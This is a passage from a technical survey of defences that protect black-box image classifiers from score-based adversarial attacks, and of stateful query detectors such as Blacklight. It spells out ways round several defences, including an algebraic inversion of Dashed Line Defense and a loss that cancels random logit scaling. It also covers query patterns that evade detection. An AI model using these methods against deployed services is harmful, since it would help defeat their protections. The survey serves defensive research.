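The RND and RFD papers both report adaptive tests, but only with dense attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested averaging with Square Attack, SignHunter (another search-based attack) and NES. The table shows their results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the accuracy when the attack submits each image once, then when it averages ten submissions, with 10,000 queries in total in both cases.

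| Attack | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.1% → 3.2% | 58.4% → 23.1% |
| SignHunter | 21.8% → 7.6% | 42.4% → 17.0% |
| NES | 58.0% → 78.8% | 77.9% → 86.0% |

Averaging removes nearly all the protection that input noise gives against Square Attack, and more than half of the protection that feature noise gives. It weakens NES, probably because NES already combines many queries in each gradient estimate, so losing nine-tenths of its steps hurts more than the extra averaging helps. Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack compare one candidate with a stored value, as Square Attack does, so the Square Attack results (first row) are probably a better guide than the NES results to how averaging would affect them.

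Qin and colleagues tested seven dense attacks with ν = 0.02 and a fixed total of 10,000 queries. Averaging ten queries raised Square Attack's success rate from 69.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.7% to 82.9% on ImageNet. SignHunter, Bandit and SimBA also improved on both datasets. ECO, another search-based attack, got worse on both. NES and the similar ZO-signSGD improved on CIFAR-10 but got worse on ImageNet.

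Qin and colleagues conclude from these results and a further theorem that averaging has only a limited effect on RND. That is hard to reconcile with their figures for Square Attack, whose failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.1% to 12.1% with averaging. According to the theorem, even unlimited averaging leaves an error term that grows with the noise, because the attacker then sees a smoothed version of the margin instead of the true one. But the theorem applies to gradient estimation, and a search-based attack can succeed on the smoothed margin as long as it ranks candidates correctly.

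The results of these tests depend on how success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues say that an adversarial example should fool a randomized model most of the time, but their formal definition uses the model's average scores, and an image can meet one criterion but not the other. For example, if a two-class model returns a margin of +1 (correct) on 60% of queries and −2 (wrong) on the other 40%, the average is −0.2, so the image counts as adversarial although the model usually labels it correctly.

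### The price in clean accuracy

Stronger noise disrupts attacks more but causes more mistakes on ordinary images. Qin and colleagues try to improve this tradeoff by fine-tuning the model on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise. They also add RND to models that others had adversarially trained on dense attacks. These models lose less accuracy to noise than ordinary models do.

The table shows their results for Square Attack with 10,000 queries. This was a dense, adaptive test in which they tuned the step size and the number of repeats to make the attack as strong as possible. "Survived" is the share of attacked images on which the attack failed.

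| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, survived | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 2.0% | 74.90% | 0.0% |
| RND, ν = 0.02 | 93.60% | 11.6% | 73.00% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning and RND, ν = 0.05 | 92.40% | 37.8% | 71.15% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 49.9% | 61.60% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and RND, ν = 0.05 | 87.40% | 73.0% | 58.15% | 38.6% |

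Against a tuned attacker, RND alone protects only about one image in ten. Fine-tuning helps considerably on CIFAR-10 but adds less than 5 points on ImageNet. Combining RND with adversarial training works best on both datasets, perhaps because adversarial training makes successful changes rarer and noise makes the remaining ones harder to find.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern with feature noise on a small CIFAR-10 network. After 1,000 queries of Square Attack, accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with RFD and 77.8% with both. Neither paper reports a sparse attack on a combined defence.

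Qin and colleagues write in their introduction that combining noise with adversarial training maintains clean accuracy, but the noise lowers the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained models by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet. This loss may still be acceptable if attacks are common. If the survival rates cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, multiplying them by clean accuracy gives an estimate of accuracy under attack for all ImageNet images. That estimate rises from about 10% with adversarial training alone to 22% with added noise.

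## Changing the scores that the model returns

A post-processing defence edits the model's scores directly, so the defender decides which scores the attacker sees. The defender cannot control how noise added to the input alters the scores, because that noise passes through the whole network first.

### Noise on uncertain answers

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise only when the model is unsure. Let F(x) be the softmax scores for image x, θ a confidence threshold and σ the noise strength. Boundary Defense returns

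F(x) if the highest score is above θ, and F(x) + V otherwise,

where V holds a fresh normal draw with standard deviation σ for each class. Ordinary images rarely get low scores in every class, but an attack often passes through such a region on its way to another label.

With θ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, Boundary Defense reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 0.5 points for ResNet-50 and 1.5 for InceptionV3. In dense, static tests on 100 images, the success rate of the targeted SimBA attack fell from 96.5% to 2%, and that of NES from 100% to 8%. The defence also hinders decision-based attackers, because its noise can change the predicted label.

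Two classes can tie at any score up to 0.5, so a threshold below 0.5 leaves some ties unprotected. When θ is 0.3, for example, an image that scores 0.41 for cat and 0.40 for dog gets no noise, and an untargeted attack can change the label from cat to dog without triggering the defence. A threshold of 0.5 would cover every tie but reduce accuracy more. On ImageNet, the loss in accuracy neared 5 points once θ passed 0.6.

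Dashtbani et al. and Javeri et al. describe Boundary Defense as adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the logits, and mention no threshold. Their results for "logit noise" are therefore not a test of the original design.

### A margin that runs backwards

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, reshape the margin so that progress looks like failure. Their defence, AAA, divides the true margin L, measured in logits, into intervals of length τ. Each interval has a midpoint

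c = (⌊L/τ⌋ + ½) · τ,

where the brackets mean rounding down. AAA then computes a false margin L′ in one of two ways:

reversed line: L′ = c − α(L − c)

sine curve: L′ = L − ατ · sin(π(1 − 2(L − c)/τ)).

Chen and colleagues set τ to 6, and α to 1 for the line and 0.7 for the curve. The table shows what an attacker would see while the true margin falls towards zero.

| True margin | Reversed line | Sine curve |
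|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 11.9 | 6.54 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 5.46 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.70 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.54 |

On the reversed line, when an attack lowers the true margin from 6.1 to 5.9, the false margin drops to 0.1. From there until the label changes, every further reduction in the true margin raises the false margin and so looks like a worse result. On the sine curve, the attack gets stuck at a true margin of about 4.3, where the false margin reaches a low point of 0.2.

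AAA still has to find logits that produce L′. It starts from the true logits and adjusts them in 100 small steps to reduce

|margin − L′| + β · |confidence − p|,

where p is a corrected confidence for the top class and β = 5 sets how much the correction matters. The second term lets AAA return more accurate confidence than the undefended model does. In a dense, static test on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 queries of Square Attack, a WideResNet with AAA kept an accuracy of 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training.

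### A random scale

Random Logit Scaling (RLS), which Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all the logits by one random number:

z′ = m · z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b for each query.

Because m is positive, the order of the classes stays the same. The margin in logits becomes m times the true margin, so a good candidate with a large m can look worse than a poor one with a small m. The main settings for (a, b) are (0.5, 10) and (0.5, 1000).

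As with noise in the input, the attack can stall if it stores one misleadingly low margin. Suppose the current candidate has a true margin of 2 and RLS draws m = 0.6, so the attack stores 1.2. A candidate with a true margin of 1 then looks better only if its own m is below 1.2. With the narrower range, this happens on about 7% of queries.

### Two branches in every interval

Dashed Line Defense (DLD), from Fu and colleagues, also divides the margin into intervals of length τ, but mixes rising and falling pieces within each one. Let b = ⌊L/τ⌋ · τ be the start of the interval. DLD returns one of two margins:

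high branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

low branch: b + hτ − h(L − b).

DLD uses the high branch if (L − b)/τ, the position within the interval, lies in a fixed set S, and the low branch otherwise. In one published example, τ = 8, h = 0.3 and S consists of the ranges 0.1–0.2, 0.3–0.4 and so on up to 0.9–1.

Suppose the current candidate has a true margin of 10. Its interval starts at 8 and its position is 2/8 = 0.25, outside S, so DLD returns 8 + 2.4 − 0.6 = 9.8. A better candidate, with a true margin of 9.2, has position 0.15, inside S, so DLD returns 8 + 2.4 + 0.84 = 11.24. The attack rejects this candidate because 11.24 is higher than the stored 9.8. The table compares three more candidates with the stored 9.8.

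| True margin | Position | Branch | Returned margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 0.15 | high | 11.24 | rejected, although better |
| 9.7 | 0.21 | low | 9.89 | rejected, although better |
| 11.6 | 0.45 | low | 9.32 | accepted, although worse |
| 7.9 | 0.99 | high | 7.93 | accepted, and better |

Once the attack holds a low-branch candidate, every better candidate in the same interval looks worse. The attack can make real progress only by reaching the interval below in a single step, which here takes a drop of more than 2.

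### Pointing the gradient the wrong way

AAA and DLD distort the margin without regard to how the image affects it. Javeri and colleagues choose the false scores by using that relationship. Write f for the true margin and f̃ for the margin that the returned scores imply. The gradients ∇f and ∇f̃ describe how each changes as the image changes. Their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) looks for scores ỹ that minimise

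⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩, with ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ,

where y holds the true scores and ξ limits the total change to them. If the inner product is negative, a small image change that lowers the returned margin will tend to raise the true one.

GCD can only approximate the solution because ∇f̃ depends on the scores that it is computing. It first computes the Jacobian, which records how each colour value affects each logit, and uses it to derive the direction that would most oppose the true gradient. A numerical solver then searches for scores that match this direction as closely as the limit allows. On ImageNet, the solver adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save time. Finally, GCD rescales the scores to sum to one and restores the original label if it has changed.

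Unlike DLD and RLS, GCD needs access to the network's internal computations, and it makes each prediction take about 15% longer. It involves no randomness, so the same image always gets the same scores.

Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the attacker wrongly accepts or rejects a small random step. The bound is the angle between the two gradients divided by 180°, minus a correction that grows with the step size. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25° to 28° for GCD and 8° to 10° for AAA. Without the correction, these angles give bounds of about 15% and 5%. A sparse swap that pushes pixels to extreme colours is a large step, so the correction may cancel the bound.

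### How the defences fared against sparse attacks

Dashtbani and colleagues ran a sparse, static test using an unmodified BruSLeAttack with up to 10,000 queries per image. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | CIFAR-10, 30 pixels | ImageNet, 100 pixels | ImageNet, 300 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.07% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
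| Input noise, 0.01 | 98.43% | 100.0% | 79.87% | 97.47% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 96.86% | 99.89% | 70.95% | 88.00% |
| Logit noise | 88.97% | 98.34% | 82.76% | 93.01% |
| Feature noise | 87.11% | 97.47% | 70.67% | 88.61% |
| RLS (0.5, 10) | 83.09% | 94.09% | 46.84% | 73.42% |
| RLS (0.5, 1000) | 54.05% | 79.36% | 37.34% | 60.76% |

RLS does better than the other random defences in every column, but the attack still succeeds on most images with the larger pixel budgets. RLS preserves the label, so the changes that fooled the undefended ImageNet network on every image would also fool the defended one.

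Javeri and colleagues also used BruSLeAttack without modification, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries. They do not state the pixel budget. The table shows this sparse test beside their static test, which used the dense, l-infinity version of Square Attack on the same network.

| Defence | Sparse BruSLeAttack | Dense Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.78% | 99.38% |
| Logit noise | 68.6% | 64.09% |
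| AAA, sine curve | 66.78% | 43.41% |
| RLS (0.5, 10) | 51.77% | 47.31% |
| GCD | 38.59% | 30.71% |

AAA more than halves the dense attack's success but reduces the sparse attack's by only 13 points. Sparse swaps may change the margin enough to skip the range where AAA reverses it, though nobody has tested this explanation. A good result against a dense attack does not guarantee a similar one against a sparse attack.

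GCD does best in both columns, but the sparse result covers only one small network. Javeri and colleagues ran no sparse attack on ImageNet. Fu and colleagues tested DLD only with the l-infinity and l2 versions of Square Attack, so there is no sparse result for DLD. None of these three papers reports an adaptive sparse attack.

### Switching direction

An attacker who knows about AAA's reversed line can exploit it by accepting candidates that raise the returned margin, since these lower the true margin. The sine curve was meant to prevent this by mixing rising and falling stretches, but two groups found very similar ways around it.

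Dashtbani and colleagues call their version Pendulum. The attack starts by lowering the returned margin. After k failures in a row, it tries to raise the margin instead, and after another k failures it switches back. With τ = 6, an attack stuck at a true margin of 4.3 can raise the returned margin until the true margin is about 1.7, then switch and lower the returned margin to zero. Raising the returned margin can also move the attack the wrong way, towards a true margin of 7.7, which wastes queries.

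Their dense, adaptive test added this rule to Square Attack against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the sine curve. The success rate rose from 45.80% to 74.88% with k = 5 and to 81.42% with k = 10, but the mean number of queries per success also rose, from 115 to 2,946 with k = 10.

Fu and colleagues waited for 23 failures before switching. In their test, which was also dense and adaptive, the accuracy of RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network defended with AAA's sine curve, fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. They allowed 2,500 queries per image, fewer than Pendulum used in its average successful attack, so a larger budget might well have lowered accuracy further.

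### DLD's worst case

Fu and colleagues tried four rules for accepting candidates in Square Attack. The ordinary rule accepts only improvements. The second accepts worse candidates half the time, and the third, simulated annealing, accepts them with a probability that falls over time. The fourth is the switching rule. The table gives the accuracy of RegNet-Y under these dense attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that it classified correctly beforehand.

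| Rule | No defence | AAA, reversed line | AAA, sine curve | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Worse candidates half the time | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |
| Switching | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |

DLD's lowest accuracy was 66.3%, much higher than the lowest for either version of AAA. On two other networks, its lowest accuracies were 60.9% and 81.4%. Fu and colleagues describe this outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy. That holds only if the attacker must pick one of these four rules.

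Simulated annealing does the most damage to DLD, but it is a poor attack on an undefended network, so DLD adds less than 5 points against it. An attacker who could escape DLD's traps with a more efficient search might do far more damage.

#### What the theorems promise

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the ordinary attack. Let ε be an upper limit on how much one search step can change the true margin, and p the probability of the high branch. If the original image has a margin of at least τ, the attack succeeds with a probability of at most

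p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋,

even with unlimited queries. The attack has to cross the last interval in steps smaller than ε, and a single low-branch candidate on the way traps it. The proof covers the randomised version of DLD, which gave almost the same results in the experiments.

With τ = 6 and p = 0.5, the bound is 0.05% for steps of up to 0.5, 3.1% for steps of up to 1 and 50% for steps of up to 3. If one step can change the margin by 6, the bound is 100%, so there is no guarantee. In the experiment, the ordinary attack succeeded on 23.6% of images, so for many of those images the steps must have been fairly large or the original margin below 6. Sparse attacks change colours abruptly, so they may fit the assumption of small steps even less well.

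For the switching attack, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the expected number of changes of direction, 2⌊(τ − 2ε)/ε⌋ · p(1 − p). With ε = 1 and the same τ and p, the bound is two changes. At 23 failed steps each, they would take 46 steps, a small part of a budget of 2,500 queries. This bound is too small to show that switching fails against DLD, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

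### Undoing DLD by arithmetic

Fu and colleagues argue that DLD works because the attacker cannot tell which branch produced a returned margin. But an attacker who knows τ and h can tell, because within an interval the low branch never returns more than b + hτ and the high branch never returns less. The two branches return the same value only at the start of the interval.

Write v for the returned margin. The attacker computes b = ⌊v/τ⌋ · τ and then recovers the true margin:

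if v − b > hτ, L = b + (v − b − hτ)/(1 − h)

otherwise, L = b + (hτ − (v − b))/h.

In the earlier example, a returned margin of 9.8 gives b = 8 and v − b = 1.8. This is below hτ = 2.4, so the true margin is 8 + 0.6/0.3 = 10. A returned margin of 11.24 gives a true margin of 8 + 0.84/0.7 = 9.2. The attacker needs one query per candidate and does not need to know S, so the calculation also works on the random version.

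If the service returns probabilities instead of logits, the attacker can first recover the difference between two logits by subtracting the logarithms of their probabilities. Heavy rounding would spoil this calculation. A defender could also try to keep τ and h secret, but both are fixed numbers that an attacker might work out from queries.

Fu and colleagues did not test this attack. If the algebra also holds for a real service, the attacker would in effect face the undefended network, which had an accuracy of only 3.1% under the ordinary dense attack. The same reasoning applies only approximately to AAA's reversed line, because AAA also adjusts the confidence. The sine curve is harder to undo because several true margins can map to the same false value.

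### Averaging against RLS

RLS draws a new multiplier for every query, so Dashtbani and colleagues tested it with an adaptive attack that averages the scores from repeated submissions of each candidate. They used Square Attack, a dense attack, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The table gives success rates by the number of submissions per candidate. The first three columns use 2,000 images and up to 1,000 search steps, and the last uses 1,000 images.

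| Defence | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.76% | 77.36% | 82.70% | 83.69% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.01% | 67.19% | 74.17% | 84.92% |
| Logit noise | 56.51% | 66.41% | 69.91% | 84.36% |
| Feature noise | 58.90% | 66.81% | 71.59% | 83.85% |
| RLS (0.5, 10) | 40.48% | 50.50% | 55.48% | 74.07% |
| RLS (0.5, 100) | 35.97% | 42.79% | 44.94% | 71.89% |
| RLS (0.5, 1000) | 36.34% | 41.22% | 42.53% | 73.24% |

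When the attack repeats each query ten times, it succeeds on 42.53% of images against RLS at its widest range, at least 27 points lower than against the other defences. With 100 repeats, it succeeds on nearly three-quarters of images, and RLS's lead shrinks to about 10 points. A budget of 10,000 queries then covers only 100 search steps, so even a short search can succeed once the scores are accurate enough.

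The strength of RLS also varies between the paper's own tests. With the range (0.5, 10), the ordinary Square Attack had a success rate of 59.85% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 69.3% on all 10,000 test images, using 10,000 queries in both cases. The network mislabels 4.47% of unaltered images. Even if the larger test counted all of those as successes, they would explain only a small part of the gap.

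### A loss that ignores the multiplier

Averaging may not be the best way to attack RLS. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the model returns the scaled logits, and all of these share the same multiplier. An attacker can cancel it by dividing one difference between logits by another, for example:

R = (logit of the true class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit).

Both differences contain the factor m, so R doesn't depend on the number RLS draws. The denominator is always positive, so R is negative exactly when the margin is. In a made-up example with three classes, the second candidate is better.

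| Candidate | True logits | m | Returned logits | Returned margin | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 3.0, 1.8, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| New | 4.5, 3.5, 1 | 5 | 22.5, 17.5, 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.29 |

The returned margin makes the new candidate look four times worse, while R ranks the two candidates correctly with one query each. R is an imperfect substitute for the margin, because a candidate can also lower R by widening the gap between the highest and lowest logits. The attacker could try other denominators, such as the standard deviation of all the logits, which may be steadier when there are 1,000 classes.

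The method also works on probabilities, because the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is m times the difference between their logits. Dashtbani and colleagues derive the equivalent relation themselves to show that RLS preserves the order of the classes. The method needs scores for at least three classes, given to enough decimal places. With a multiplier of 500 and a logit gap of 2, the smaller probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the larger. A computer stores it as zero, so the ratio is lost.

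This argument is algebraic, and neither Dashtbani and colleagues nor Javeri and colleagues test it with a sparse or a dense attack. Until someone tests it, the averaging results are weak evidence of how well RLS would work against an attacker who sees every score.

### Adaptive tests of gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues tested GCD on a vision transformer for ImageNet against two dense versions of Square Attack, one with averaging over ten queries and one with Pendulum.

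| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine curve | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| RLS (0.5, 10) | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| GCD | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

They treat the last column as the worst case, which puts GCD 6 points ahead of RLS. But the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of images against GCD on the same network, more often than either adaptive attack. Counting that result cuts GCD's lead to about 2 points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 images.

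Neither attack suits GCD. GCD has no randomness, so submitting the same image ten times wastes nine queries, and Pendulum was built for AAA's regular curve. GCD has not yet been tested against an attack designed around how it chooses its scores.

### What the user loses

A defence that preserves the label does not hinder decision-based attacks, and it can make the scores less useful to honest users. For example, a doctor or a moderation team may rely on the confidence scores to decide which images need a second look.

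Dashtbani and colleagues measure the damage with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10, the undefended ResNet-18 has a calibration error of 0.0268. AAA's sine curve lowers it to 0.0220, while RLS raises it to an average of 0.0401 with the range (0.5, 10) and 0.0448 with (0.5, 1000).

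The last figure looks small only because the network is so accurate. A classifier that always reported 100% confidence would have a calibration error equal to its error rate, which is 0.0447 for this network. The widest range therefore gives almost every prediction a confidence near 100%, and the user learns little beyond the label. The ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 is right about 76% of the time, so the same behaviour would give it a calibration error of about 0.24.

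Dashtbani and colleagues also report that RLS with the range (0.5, 10) distorts the scores less than input noise does, as measured by average l2 distance on CIFAR-10. Javeri and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where they measured distortion as the sum of the absolute changes to all the scores. This sum averaged 0.11 for input noise, 0.26 for logit noise, 0.28 for AAA, 0.33 for RLS and 0.58 for GCD. The average for GCD exceeds its limit of 0.5, perhaps because GCD rescales the scores after the solver has applied the limit.

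DLD can badly mislead users about individual images. With its experimental settings (τ = 6 and h = 0.3), a true margin of 5.9 falls on the low branch and becomes 0.03. If only two classes are in contention, the user sees 51% confidence instead of 99.7%. A true margin of 0.1 becomes 1.87, which turns a near tie into 87% confidence. Fu and colleagues note that a smaller τ distorts the scores less but weakens the defence.

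## Detecting an attack from its sequence of queries

Adversarial training, random noise and altered scores all handle each query separately. But a sparse attack may submit thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Stateful detection looks for these near-copies. It can also catch attackers who see only labels, and it leaves honest users' scores unchanged.

A stateful detector converts each query into a compact code, compares it with stored codes, and flags the query or its sender if enough match. The operator can then reject the query, ban the account, or do both.

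### One history per account

Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced stateful detection in 2019. Their detector, as described in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022), encodes each query as a list of numbers, using a neural network trained to judge similarity. It then finds the most similar earlier queries from the same account, and flags the account if their average similarity to the new query is above a threshold.

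An attacker can get round a ban by opening new accounts. Li and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with eight dense attacks, changing them only so that the attacker switched accounts after each ban. The detector took 52 to 54 queries on average to catch an account. In one example, the attack succeeded after the model had answered 322 queries and the detector had rejected six. The bans did not lower the success rate of any of the eight attacks.

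Putting all accounts into one shared history would solve this problem, but the search is too slow. Searching a million stored CIFAR-10 images took 12 seconds per query, while the classifier took 0.05 seconds.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues propose, uses one history for all accounts and a much faster comparison. On ImageNet, it works as follows:

1. Add a secret random offset to each colour value, wrap the result round if it passes 255, and round it down into one of six bands, each up to 50 steps wide.
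2. Write the 150,528 colour values in one long row and take every run of 50 consecutive values. This gives 150,479 overlapping windows.
3. Apply a one-way hash function, with a second secret value, to each window. The result is a number that looks random and changes completely if any rounded value in the window changes.
4. Sort the hashes and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

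On CIFAR-10 the windows are 20 values long, and the other settings are the same. Two similar images share most of their windows, so they share most of their top 50 hashes. An attacker who doesn't know the secret values cannot predict which windows the fingerprint will use.

A fingerprint needs at most 1.6 kilobytes, so a million of them need about 1.6 gigabytes, which Li and colleagues round up to 2. They cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook, and storing one day's fingerprints at that rate would take about 480 gigabytes. Blacklight stores the hashes in a lookup table, so the search time stays about the same as the number of hashes grows. With a million stored queries, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on a desktop processor.

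In static tests with eight dense attacks on four datasets, Blacklight detected every attack, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. It usually flagged an attack within 2 to 8 queries, but took 18 to 42 to flag Boundary Attack, a label-only method that starts from a different picture and slowly approaches the original.

### How much two sparse queries can differ

A dense attack can change values in every window, so Blacklight relies on rounding to hide most of the small changes. A sparse attack pushes pixels to extreme colours, which rounding does not hide, but leaves most windows unchanged.

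Two queries that start from the same ImageNet picture and each change 100 pixels differ in at most 200 pixels, or 600 colour values. Each value lies in at most 50 windows, so at most 30,000 of the 150,479 windows differ, or about 20%. If the three colour values of a pixel are adjacent in the row, they share most of their windows, and the limit drops to about 7%. The table uses the higher limit.

| Pair of queries | Pixels that differ | Windows that differ, at most | Average share of the 50 hashes from unchanged windows, at least |
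|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets of 100 pixels | 200 | 19.9% | 40 |
| The original and a set of 100 pixels | 100 | 10.0% | 45 |
| Before and after a swap of 15 pixels | 30 | 3.0% | 48.5 |
| Before and after a swap of 2 pixels | 4 | 0.4% | 49.8 |
| Two separate sets of 300 pixels | 600 | 59.8% | 20 |

An earlier version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) bounds the chance that two images share enough hashes to be flagged, treating the hashes as random and distinct. If 20% of the windows differ, the number of hashes in one fingerprint that come from unchanged windows is roughly binomial, with 50 draws and a probability of 0.8. Blacklight flags the pair when both fingerprints contain at least 26 such hashes. Each fingerprint has about a 2 in a million chance of containing fewer, so Blacklight would miss the pair at most about 4 times in a million.

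By this arithmetic, Blacklight should catch a 100-pixel attack on its second query. The guarantee no longer holds at 300 pixels, because two unrelated sets of pixels can then change more than half of the windows. But Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack build each candidate from the previous best one, so most of their queries would still closely match an earlier query.

Changing a given number of pixels affects a larger share of the windows in a small image. On CIFAR-10, two queries that each change 10 pixels can differ in 39% of the windows, which leaves an average of about 30 hashes from unchanged windows in each fingerprint. But replacing a single pixel changes at most 4% of the windows, so the steps of a search should still be easy to link.

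These figures come from a calculation, not from measured detection rates. Real pictures contain flat areas where many windows are identical, so their hashes are less varied than the calculation assumes.

### A test with Sparse-RS

Li and colleagues ran one sparse, static test. It used the version of Sparse-RS that searches for a universal patch, a single patch meant to fool the classifier on many images. The table shows the results.

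| Dataset | Success without Blacklight | Success with Blacklight | Share of queries flagged | Average queries to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 32.9% | 0% | 98.4% | 8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 10.8% | 0% | 98.9% | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.7% | 0% | 97.6% | 12 |
| ImageNet | 27.7% | 0% | 98.7% | 9 |

Blacklight detected every attack, although it needed more queries to do so than for most dense attacks. One possible reason is that a universal attack has to try its patch on several images, and two different images with the same patch have few windows in common.

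The 0% success rates are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear, because the attack often failed even without a defence and was slow, averaging about 92,000 queries on ImageNet. An attack that changes scattered pixels in a single image is much faster, but its queries should also be easier to link to one another. Li and colleagues did not test that version.

### False alarms on ordinary images

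Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million ordinary ImageNet pictures. Li and colleagues also tested it on 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 keywords. The false-alarm rate again averaged 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail".

Li and colleagues first removed exact duplicates, an average of 1,036 per keyword. Blacklight would have flagged these too, raising the false-alarm rate to about 1.7%. An operator could avoid these extra false alarms by answering an exact duplicate with the stored scores. This would also stop attackers from repeating a query and averaging the answers to get around a random defence. Li and colleagues don't test this combination.

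Successive video frames are a harder case. On about 554,000 frames from YouTube videos of faces, again without exact duplicates, the false-alarm rate was 1.74%. It can be far higher for a fixed camera, where most of the background stays the same from one picture to the next.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) compared Blacklight with its own detector on sequences of 50 ImageNet-sized images, with 100 sequences of each kind. The attack sequences came from five dense attacks. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged.

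| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, retuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated ImageNet pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of one picture with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive stills from a camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The 18 false alarms on unrelated pictures are consistent with the much lower rate that Li and colleagues report. If each picture has a 0.37% chance of triggering an alarm, a sequence of 50 pictures has a 17% chance of triggering at least one. The same calculation cannot explain the 96 alarms on camera stills, since even a rate of 1.74% would give only about 58. Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms, but the retuned version missed more than half of the attacks.

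### Using the order of the scores

The detector that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 first looks for similar queries, then checks how their scores change over time. An attack uses earlier answers to choose its next query, so its scores tend to follow a trend. Lee and colleagues expect no such trend in the scores of harmless pictures, even similar ones.

The first stage resembles Blacklight but rounds to wider bands of 80 steps, with some randomness, and compares randomly chosen windows. It counts a query as similar to earlier ones if more than 7 of 75 windows match on ImageNet, or more than 33 of 45 on CIFAR-10. The detector groups similar queries into sequences and passes a sequence to the second stage once it has 15 queries.

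The second stage takes the class predicted for the first query and follows its score through the whole sequence. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones. For n queries, the test computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρⱼ² / (n − j),

where ρⱼ is the correlation between scores that are j queries apart. A large Q gives a small p-value, which is the probability of seeing correlations at least this strong if the order meant nothing. The detector flags the sequence if the p-value is below 0.025.

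For example, with 15 queries and only neighbouring scores compared (j = 1), a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6 and a p-value of about 0.010, so the detector flags the sequence. It doesn't flag a sequence with a correlation of 0.4, which gives Q = 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.088.

Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack should produce this kind of pattern, because each candidate differs only slightly from the best one so far and the true class's score gradually falls. Lee and colleagues didn't test either attack. Scores from harmless queries can also follow a trend, for instance when a person walks towards a camera or the light fades. None of the 100 sequences of successive stills triggered an alarm, but that is a small sample of what cameras record.

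In another test, Lee and colleagues hid dense attacks among 7,000 harmless images, 2,000 of them camera stills. At ImageNet size, Blacklight wrongly flagged an average of 42% of the harmless images, compared with 6% for the new detector. The new rate is much lower, but a service with a similar mix of images would still wrongly flag 60,000 of every million harmless images.

The new detector used little memory in these tests, with at most 7.5 megabytes for the windows and 17.9 megabytes for the scores. But each test sequence had only about 30,000 queries, and the detector discards old sequences when its list is full. On a busy service, it would need more memory or would discard the sequences from slow attacks sooner.

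### Attacks that vary their queries

Attackers can evade stateful detection by making their queries less alike, but this also makes the answers less useful to the search. All the published tests of this approach covered here use dense attacks.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against several adaptive attacks. When they let two label-only attacks make changes four times as large as usual, Blacklight detected only 40% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Their strongest attack designed to evade Blacklight succeeded on at most 25% of images against a version without the secret offset. With the offset, the same kind of attack never succeeded, even when the attacker knew all the other settings. Many of its queries escaped detection, but they had changed too much to guide the search.

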